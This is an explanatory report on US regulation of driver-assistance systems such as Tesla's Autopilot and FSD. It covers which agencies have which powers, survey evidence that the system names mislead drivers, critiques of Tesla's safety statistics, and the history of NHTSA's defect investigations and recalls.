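# Why US regulators have been slow to act on misleading driver-assistance marketing

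## What is driver assistance, and which agencies police what is said about it?

Driver assistance refers to car features that do part of the driving while a person stays in charge. The most capable ones in wide use steer and control speed at the same time, sometimes for an hour at a stretch, but the driver must watch the road and be able to take over at once. Car makers have sold such features in the United States under brand names since the mid-2010s, and some of the names and marketing claims suggested that the car could drive itself. Tesla has drawn the most criticism, for the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Critics attribute regulators' slow response to industry influence or the money at stake. Thin staffing and the limits of the law are less sinister explanations. This section starts with the law because it determines what each agency can do.

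### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. *Levels of Automation*, a consumer chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator), uses the same instruction for Levels 0 to 2: "You drive, you monitor." At Level 0 the car gives warnings or brakes in an emergency. At Level 1 it continuously controls either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it controls both. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver, though it works only within limited service areas. Level 5 would remove those limits.

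A commuter on a highway is using a Level 2 system when adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead and lane centring holds the car between the lines. If a fire engine is stopped in the lane and the car does not slow down, the commuter is responsible for braking, whatever the software is doing. A passenger in the back of a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco is using a Level 4 system. If the taxi comes to the same fire engine, the passenger has no duty even to look up, because the system does the driving and the company that runs it is responsible for how well it drives.

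The level therefore records who has the duty to watch the road, not how well the software drives. A Level 2 car that covers a hundred miles without a mistake is still a Level 2 car, because its maker has left that duty with the driver. Drivers can easily lose sight of this difference. *Levels of Automation* (2023), a note by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, reminded readers that no car then on sale could run without continuous human supervision. In 2025, NHTSA was still telling consumers that even the highest level available to them required their undivided attention.

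Four Level 2 products matter most here. Tesla's Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring feature, Autosteer. Tesla fitted Autopilot to every car for nearly seven years, then dropped Autosteer from new US cars in January 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription*, 2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month, also steers on city streets. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. General Motors' Super Cruise is also hands-free, on highways the company has mapped, and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

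### Four bodies and their powers

NHTSA writes the federal safety standards for cars, but it does not approve a model before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, which is called self-certification. Few of those standards cover driver assistance. In its 2026 recommendations to NHTSA, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, complained of an "overall lack of federal guidelines" for putting Level 2 into cars. Part of the reason is that NHTSA traditionally writes a standard only after a technology has matured. In a bulletin on its enforcement powers, NHTSA (2016) acknowledged that this takes time and "strongly encouraged" manufacturers, in the meantime, to find and fix safety problems before their products reached the road.

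NHTSA's enforcement powers begin once cars are on the road. It can investigate, seek civil penalties and order a recall, which requires the maker to notify owners and fix the fault for free. It does not need a safety standard to do any of this. It also counts software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment, which is important for products that change every few weeks by download.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special responsibility for cars, but it enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters. The FTC (2025) describes how it pursues a case. Staff can send a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents, testify and answer written questions. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that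 the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may then settle by consent order or fight the charge before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the full Commission and to a federal court. The Commission can also go directly to court for an injunction.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first ordinary deceptive claim. It can win penalties if the company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule, or if it knowingly uses a practice that the Commission has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. NHTSA posts a list of its open defect cases every month, but FTC investigations are generally secret, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the FTC is investigating a car's advertising.

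The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot force anyone to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, a 2016 briefing for Congress, it investigates every civil aviation accident but only selected highway ones, determines the cause, and issues recommendations. Agencies within the Department of Transportation, including NHTSA, must respond within 90 days but may refuse. At the time of the briefing, about 82 per cent of the board's recommendations across all kinds of transport had nonetheless led to changes it found acceptable. Unlike a regulator, which must consider cost, the board ignores it when drafting recommendations. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and called for performance requirements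 for partial automation, which only NHTSA could write.

The fourth body is a state agency, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the companies that make and sell cars there. State law forbids licence holders to advertise misleadingly, and the DMV can enforce this by suspending their licences. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) reported that California threatened to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days over how it advertised its systems. The threat covered Tesla's factory in Fremont as well as its showrooms in the state.

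### How a defect case proceeds

Most complaints to NHTSA do not lead to a formal investigation. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints from consumers, judged that 32,482 needed a closer look, and counted 88 formal investigations, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which reviews the complaints, also reads the quarterly figures that manufacturers must file on deaths, injuries and warranty claims, and follows lawsuits and news reports. Since 2021 car makers have had to report certain crashes that happen with driver assistance in use.

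Staff then score each suspected fault by severity and frequency on a grid. In the generic grid, a fault that can kill and gives the driver no warning rates yellow at the lowest frequency and red at all others, while a fault that causes only minor injuries rates green at all but the highest. A driver-assistance system that misses a stopped truck and sounds no alert would rate near the top of the grid, provided that investigators regard the crash as a failure of the car.

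The office director decides whether to open a case after a weekly meeting at which investigators present the candidates. In the first formal stage, the preliminary evaluation, the investigator publishes a summary of the issue and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter that demands technical documents, complaints and crash records. If the answers leave the question open, the office moves to an engineering analysis, in which it can test vehicles, survey owners and send requests to rival manufacturers for comparison. The office aims to finish the first stage in 120 days and the second in 365, but *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (Transportation Department Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that it seldom met these targets in the sampled cases.

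An investigation of Tesla's FSD is now midway through this process. On 2 July 2026 the office told Tesla that it had upgraded a preliminary evaluation of FSD, numbered in the 2024 series, to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) alleges that FSD fails to notice when glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded its view, and so fails to warn the driver properly. The file covers nine crashes. Investigators gave Tesla until 12 August to provide monthly mileage in each driving mode, internal papers on its move to cameras alone, and a list of every form of misuse it considered while developing the system. A company that does not answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

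Usually the manufacturer announces a recall during the investigation, and NHTSA records an "influenced recall" without ruling that a defect exists. The manufacturer also has its own duty to report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it.

If the evidence points to a defect and the manufacturer will not act, the office may convene a panel of NHTSA experts and then send a recall request letter, which is not binding. To compel a recall, the agency must make an initial decision that a defect exists, notify the manufacturer and publish the decision with its evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the manufacturer may then argue that there is no defect or that the defect is unrelated to safety, and any interested person may also take part. The procedural rule in FindLaw's *Initial determinations and public meetings*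 (2025) allows about 30 days before a public meeting or a deadline for written comments, and it rules out cross-examination of witnesses. The Administrator, who heads NHTSA, weighs the file and the arguments and makes a final decision. If that decision goes against the manufacturer, NHTSA orders it to notify owners and fix the defect.

Even then the manufacturer can refuse, and the Justice Department has to sue in federal court. While the suit runs, the government may order a provisional notice to owners. Under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, the notice must disclose that a defect was found and that the manufacturer is contesting the finding. A judge may suspend enforcement only if the failure to notify is reasonable and the manufacturer has shown that it is likely to win, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 30121*. To force a recall, the government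 therefore has to prove the defect inside the agency and may have to prove it again before a judge. Both sides have reason to settle well before that, and the manufacturer knows how much work the agency would have to do.

### What the law counts as a defect

Congress defined a defect circularly, as any defect in performance, construction, a component or material, so the courts had to decide what counts as one. The leading decision, from a federal appeals court in 1975, concerned pickup-truck wheels whose failures General Motors blamed on owners who overloaded them. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, meaning more than a trivial number, and that normal operation includes owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The government does not have to identify the engineering cause if the record of failures is bad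 enough. When it does know the cause, as it may with software, NHTSA holds that a defect can exist before any failure occurs on the road.

A defect triggers a recall only if it relates to safety, meaning that it creates an unreasonable risk of future crashes, injury or death. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the court accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries could be unreasonable when the hazard was grave.

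Neither test clearly applies to a brand name, because the statute covers a vehicle's design, construction and performance, and the word "Autopilot" on a website is none of these. But NHTSA can consider how people will use the car. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA applied the idea of foreseeable abuse to drivers' attention. One example was an electronic gearshift that gives no feel of which gear is engaged, so drivers get out of the car wrongly believing it is in park. Another, much closer to Autopilot, was a semi-autonomous system that lets the driver give up control without adequately providing for the moment when a distracted driver must take it back. NHTSA wrote that such a system may be an unreasonable risk.

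By this reasoning, a misleading name or an advertisement that encourages owners to relax is evidence that the company could have foreseen their inattention, so its warnings and driver monitoring have to be good enough to deal with it. The manufacturer can reply that the manual and the screen both tell drivers to supervise, and that a driver who ignores them has caused the crash. The case then depends on whether the safeguards were adequate, which is an engineering question, and the wording of the advertisement is only background.

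The legal basis for NHTSA's theory is also weak. According to its own disclaimer, the 2016 bulletin is guidance without the force of law. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule in force since 27 May 2026, restored a formal requirement for such disclaimers wherever guidance recommends more than the law requires. It also gave companies an express right to invoke the rule's procedural protections when the department brings proceedings against them. The 1975 decision is binding, but it was about overloaded trucks. Applying it to a driver looking at a phone is NHTSA's own interpretation of the law, though a fairly natural one.

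### Crashes in one agency, advertising in another

This divides the work awkwardly. NHTSA receives the crash reports, employs the engineers and can demand a manufacturer's internal files, but the strongest order it can give is to notify owners and repair the car. The FTC can order a company to stop making a claim, but it collects no crash reports, so a crash involving a driver who trusted a slogan too far will appear in NHTSA's files first. The law allows the FTC to share confidential material with other enforcement agencies but does not require it to, and neither agency has to open a case because of what the other finds. The NTSB investigates only a few road crashes. It can connect a crash to a driver's misplaced trust, but must then persuade somebody else to act. California can punish the companies it licenses for misleading advertising under state law.

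NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla illustrates this division of authority. It listed fifteen public claims about FSD, including the website slogan "Drives for You" and a reply in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a user that texting at the wheel was possible depending on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA asked whether each claim implied more automation than the system has. If Tesla said yes, that would help investigators show that drivers did not understand their duty to step in when fog or glare blinded the cameras, and it could strengthen the case for a software recall, but NHTSA would still have no power to make Tesla remove the slogan.

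## Do the names and claims mislead drivers, and does that make driving less safe?

A slogan such as "Drives for You" makes driving less safe only if buyers more or less believe it and watch the road less closely as a result. Researchers have good evidence that some names lead people to overestimate what a system can do, and that drivers pay less attention when a Level 2 system is on. They have much less evidence that the names cause the inattention, because each name comes with a different car, different software and different owners.

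### What people think the names allow

The best-known test of the names is a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) describes how researchers asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura shared. The drivers were told the names, but not who made the systems or what they did. Each answered questions about two of the systems, picked at random. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 per cent for any other name. Drivers were also much more likely to think that texting, reading a book or looking at the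 scenery would be safe with Autopilot, and 6 per cent thought a nap would be, compared with 3 per cent for the other names.

Super Cruise had an odd result. It was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so "yes" was close to the right answer, but at most a third of respondents said yes. They were guessing from the names, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

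Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. The objection is partly fair, because owners have had the manual, the on-screen warnings and some experience of the car's mistakes, while respondents had only a name. But the law on deceptive advertising protects people before they buy, and shoppers are more like the survey's respondents than like experienced owners.

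For *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), IIHS then surveyed about 600 regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, roughly 200 for each. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT users. With samples of that size, the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot users is only just larger than chance alone would produce, but the gap between either group and ProPILOT users is far too large to be due to chance.

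Super Cruise owners trusted their system most in 2022, although its name had sounded fairly modest to the general public in 2019. IIHS suggested several reasons, including the system's hands-free design and television commercials in which drivers patted their laps and clapped along to a song. The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and men were the majority in both groups but not among Nissan owners. Because of these differences, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) warn in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the journal version of the survey, that the results may not generalise.

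IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey, which included Ford owners and compared systems by how they respond to manual steering. BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the wheel within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. That difference could shape drivers' habits whatever the system is called.

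All of these surveys record what people say, and a driver who thinks a nap would be safe may never have taken one. To separate the effect of a name from the effect of the car, researchers would have to put the same system into the same cars under two names and film the drivers, which none of the IIHS surveys did.

### Why drivers stop watching

In an ordinary car, a driver who looks at a phone for too long drifts towards the next lane and is startled into paying attention. A good Level 2 system removes that warning by keeping the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. After reading dozens of messages without incident, the driver learns that looking away has no consequences. When the system does fail, the driver has to look up, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. At 70 miles an hour, the car covers about 500 feet in five seconds. Better software does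 not necessarily help, at least at first, because drivers who stay alert when the system makes a mistake every ten miles may stop watching when it makes one every thousand.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab gave 29 volunteers a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks each. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when they drove unaided. Volvo's software changed twice during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, recruited because they drove a lot on highways, did not become more distracted, but they were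 distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the start.

In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about half when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate at which reminders escalated to louder warnings fell by 64 per cent.

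Although escalations fell, drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder than they had at the beginning. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. The sample was small, with 14 drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out. Autopilot then monitored drivers only through a steering-wheel sensor. Tesla has since added a cabin camera, so nudging the wheel may no longer be enough.

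Volvo's volunteers drifted too, under a name with "Assist" in it. That is awkward for anyone who blames the word "Autopilot" alone.

NHTSA's crash files give an idea of what can happen when drivers' attention drifts. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the analysis that closed the agency's Autopilot investigation, covers crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead of it. Staff could work out how long the hazard had been in view in 109 of them. In 59 of those, an attentive driver would have seen it for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of the 59 for more than ten. Staff could also reconstruct the driver's reaction in 135 incidents, and in 82 per cent of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its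 path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

Those drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. But the files contain only crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up in time, and distracted people in cars without Autopilot also crash.

NHTSA put most of the blame on design. It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. It also noted that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Staff wrote that the name "Autopilot" suggests a driver who is not in control, whereas rivals preferred words such as "assist" and "team". This was a judgement rather than a measured effect, but the agency's closing summary said that the design had opened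 a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

It is harder to say whether Level 2 systems make driving more dangerous on balance. They could prevent crashes, for instance by keeping a longer gap to the car ahead. IIHS (2024) looked for such a benefit in the records of older BMW and Nissan models, and the Nissan results seemed promising at first. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 54 per cent fewer. But Jessica Cicchino, the institute's head of research, found that the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where people have little reason to use the system, and largest in the dark. The cars with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have good headlights.

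Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on in any given crash, and newer systems may do better. At least for those two brands, her result weakens the argument that partial automation prevents enough crashes to make up for some inattention, but it is not evidence of harm.

### Is FSD seven or ten times safer?

Tesla says its system greatly reduces crashes. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Tesla's chair repeated the figure in November, at a shareholder meeting where Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes, or roughly seven times safer. The seven-times figure was still on Tesla's website when Reuters (2026) asked eleven traffic-safety researchers to examine the method. Ten called the statistics misleading marketing.

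Tesla counts its own major collisions mainly by airbag deployments. For the national average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car was towed. Many cars are towed when no airbag has deployed, so the national count includes milder crashes than Tesla's. Tesla says the tow-away sample is the closest in severity to its own count, since the broader federal database consists mostly of minor damage and the narrower one covers only deaths. But the tow-away sample also records whether airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's claimed advantage fell from ten times to about three.

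Benedetti did not accept the figure of three either, because the comparison has other faults. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and the typical American car is 12.8, so the national figure includes many cars without automatic emergency braking or blind-spot warnings. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The shorter window can leave out crashes in which a driver took over from FSD in a bad situation and tried for ten seconds to get out of it.

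Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal put these points to NHTSA in a letter of 16 June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026) and added that Tesla's data leave out some crashes. Most of the letter relies on the Reuters investigation, so it is not independent evidence, but other sources support the point about missing data. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that Tesla does not learn of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones, because a car can report a crash only if it has a phone signal and an undamaged antenna. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), a critique by a Carnegie Mellon engineer, mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data.

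An example with invented numbers shows how these choices add up. Suppose three groups of cars each drive 100 million miles. The first group, the national fleet, has 100 crashes that end with a tow, and an airbag fires in 40 of them. The second, newer cars without the driver-assistance feature, has 25 airbag crashes. The third is cars using the feature, and the maker counts 20 airbag crashes for them. It leaves out four in which the driver switched the feature off between five and 30 seconds before impact, and one that destroyed the antenna.

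| Comparison (invented figures) | Baseline crashes | Crashes with the feature | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National tow-away crashes against the maker's airbag crashes | 100 | 20 | 5 times |
| Airbag crashes on both sides | 40 | 20 | 2 times |
| Airbag crashes, newer cars only | 25 | 20 | 1.25 times |
| The same, with a 30-second window | 25 | 24 | 1.04 times |
| The same, with the missing crash restored | 25 | 25 | none |

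The software performs identically in every row. Only the switch to airbag crashes has a published estimate for Tesla, and the other corrections could be smaller or larger than in the example. A 30-second window also includes some crashes that the feature had nothing to do with, so the fair count is between 20 and 24 before adding the missing crash. One error may count against Tesla. The company cites a NHTSA estimate that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, which would make the national record look better than it is. The effect is presumably smaller for crashes that need a tow truck.

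Tesla's better argument compares FSD with its own cars under manual control, since the vehicles are similar and their collisions are recorded by the same reporting system. On the figures Koopman used, FSD covered 8.9 million miles per major collision, about 1.8 times the 5 million covered by manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier prepared to win approval in Europe, reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, which would make it about 1.7 to 3.2 times safer. That would still be a large benefit if it were real.

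According to the dossier, Tesla could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on and tend to take over when the road gets difficult, so more of the dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. Drivers who pay for FSD may also differ from those who do not. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous, and that Tesla's report was not enough to determine which.

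Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure FSD together with the person supervising it. It could not show how safely the car drives when that person stops watching, and a claim of "ten times safer" may encourage drivers to do that.

### Tesla's defence of the names

Tesla's main defense is that it tells everyone to supervise the system. It has argued that nobody can buy one of its cars without seeing "clear and repeated statements" about the limits of the technology, according to MotorBiscuit. Its cars also monitor the driver with a camera and a steering sensor, and if the driver does not respond to escalating warnings, the car slows to a stop. A federal appeals court gave Tesla's argument some support in December 2025, in a case investors brought over the company's marketing. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports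 that the judges pointed to Tesla's statement that the technology needed a "fully attentive driver". But the ruling set no precedent and concerned what investors had heard, not what car buyers understood.

The drivers in NHTSA's files had Tesla's warnings and still failed to brake. When Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, it accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. Its public messages have also contradicted its manuals, and in May 2024 a NHTSA official asked the company to "revisit its communications" for that reason (Krisher, 2024, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, Associated Press). The agency later objected to a function that, in its view, promoted FSD to drowsy drivers, who are the least able to supervise it, and called this inconsistent with Tesla's manuals. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting,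 Musk said Tesla was almost comfortable with letting people text at the wheel. Drivers who hear that from the chief executive have some reason to take the manual less seriously.

When Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the California ruling that its names were misleading, it also argued that nobody had proved buyers were confused. The usual test for deception does not require such proof, but there is some direct evidence. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026), a poll that Tesla commissioned for the California case found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is scornful of the lawsuit and does not give the poll's wording, so the figure needs some caution. Tesla may have better evidence. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked the company for all the research it had used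 to evaluate what consumers understand about FSD, and for its data on how quickly drivers react when they have to take over.

Tesla argued in 2023, on free-speech grounds, that California's advertising rules restrict speech that is "truthful and nonmisleading". That argument depends on whether the names mislead. The evidence that they do is strongest for "Autopilot", which IIHS included in a survey. IIHS has not done a comparable survey of "Full Self-Driving", but that name is easier to judge because a Level 2 system does not fully drive itself.

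Tesla's remaining argument is that the California DMV knew about "Autopilot" from 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" from 2016 and raised no objection for years. In 2023 the company said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). This may bear on whether a penalty is fair, but it doesn't change what buyers understand the names to mean. Delay does weaken the regulators' position, though, because Tesla can cite each year they left the names alone as approval.

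## What has the federal vehicle-safety regulator done about these systems?

Since August 2021, NHTSA has always had at least one investigation of Tesla's driver assistance open, and since April 2024 it has been investigating Ford's as well. It opened these cases because cars had crashed or broken traffic laws, not because of the systems' names or advertising. Its staff cited the marketing as a possible reason why drivers were not ready to take over.

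| Subject | Opened | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, after a death in Florida | 2016 | Closed January 2017, no defect found |
| Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles | August 2021 | Recall December 2023, closed April 2024 |
| Unexpected braking in Tesla's Models 3 and Y | February 2022 | Closed July 2026 |
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | No outcome announced |
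| Ford BlueCruise | April 2024 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Tesla's Actually Smart Summon | January 2025 | Closed April 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | Tesla's answers due by April 2026 |

### From the Florida crash to the Autopilot recall

The 2016 case followed the death of a Tesla driver whose car, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. NHTSA asked Tesla what its cars could do when another vehicle cut across their path. Tesla replied that its collision warning and automatic braking used radar and a camera to detect vehicles moving in the same general direction as the car. By that description, the systems were not designed to detect a truck coming from the side. NHTSA closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect.

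It is hard to identify what failed when a car works as designed and its maker tells drivers to watch the road. NHTSA's 2016 bulletin addressed this difficulty by treating a driver's foreseeable inattention as something the maker has to design for. But the agency did not get a recall of Autopilot on that basis until the end of 2023, some months after the Warrenton crash, in which a Tesla again hit a truck turning across its path.

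The second investigation began on 13 August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA sent Tesla an 11-page letter of questions at the end of that month. In October it asked why the company had not declared a recall when it sent owners a software update to help Autopilot detect emergency vehicles.

The question matters even though the cars got the update either way. A recall obliges the maker to describe the defect publicly, notify owners and report every quarter on how many cars it has fixed. It also lets NHTSA reopen the matter if the fix does not work. If a maker sends out an update without announcing it, outsiders may never learn that there was a problem. Tesla sent part of its answers by the October deadline and, as Reuters reported, asked NHTSA to keep all of them confidential.

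The office upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. By then it was looking at more than a dozen crashes into emergency vehicles, according to Hawkins in *The federal government’s Tesla Autopilot investigation is moving into a new phase*. The investigation was still open on 26 July 2023, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the agency had learned of a new Autopilot setting that let people drive for extended periods without the usual prompts. It demanded an explanation by 25 August. CarExpert reported that Ann Carlson, who then ran the agency, had just said the public would hopefully hear something "relatively soon".

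Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, two years and four months after the case began. It covered 2,031,220 cars across every model Tesla had built with any version of Autopilot. Tesla said that the "prominence and scope" of the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a download that added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, and more checks away from controlled-access highways and near traffic lights. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer.

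NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its staff had found at least 13 fatal crashes, and many more with serious injuries, in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. They wrote that their work agreed with Tesla's conclusion in the recall filing. Because Tesla had filed the recall after talks with the agency, NHTSA never had to formally decide that Autopilot was defective. Two million cars got a remedy without a hearing or a lawsuit, but Tesla devised that remedy, and NHTSA got no ruling on driver inattention that it could cite in the next case.

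### Did the recall work?

On the day it closed the case, NHTSA opened another to check the remedy. Investigators had several reasons to doubt it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). They knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. One part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall, which raised the question from October 2021 again.

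The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence. NHTSA's summary listed no injuries in them, and without the number of miles driven, nobody can tell whether crashes became rarer after the update. The agency's own tests are stronger evidence. Staff compared the driver warnings in cars with and without the update and, when they covered the cabin camera of an updated car, found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This suggests that a driver who covered the camera would get warnings no sooner than before the recall.

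According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 per cent of those recalled, had the update by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a dealer visit seldom reach that rate. But the figure counts only installations, so it doesn't show whether the update works.

Tesla's answers in this case were due on 1 July 2024, but NHTSA (2024) extended the deadline for the remaining answers to 28 August. The agency has announced no outcome since, and the case appears to still be open more than two years after it began. Because Tesla no longer fits Autosteer to new US cars, any further remedy would mostly apply to cars that people already own.

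### Fog, glare and red lights

Tesla recalled FSD in 2022 over a setting that let cars roll through stop signs, and again in 2023 over how it behaved at intersections. The two investigations now open are larger, and concern what the system detects and what information it gives the driver.

NHTSA opened its low-visibility case on 17 October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes, including one in which a car on FSD killed a pedestrian in Arizona. FSD relies on cameras alone, since Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. To compensate, Tesla wrote software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the case, reports that in the crashes reviewed, this software either missed ordinary conditions that had impaired the cameras or raised no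 alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed other crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to its software for detecting poor visibility. NHTSA opened its case less than four months after the report, so most of the delay up to that point came before the agency had Tesla's account of the crash. After that the agency was slow. When it upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, 17 months after opening it, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes then in NHTSA's file if it had been installed.

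The upgraded case covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million at the start, and NHTSA added six recent incidents for analysis. Staff suspected they had undercounted crashes. Tesla had told them that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on. In August 2025 the agency had opened a separate audit of late crash reports from Tesla, covering an estimated 2.6 million cars (NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025)).

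NHTSA issued its information request on 2 July 2026, three and a half months after the upgrade. Much of the request concerns engineering. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons for that decision and any safety testing behind it. It also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over at the first stage. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* treats the title as near proof that Tesla knew cameras alone were inadequate. That may be right, but the document is not public, and a title is weak evidence of its conclusions. NHTSA said only that the document is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

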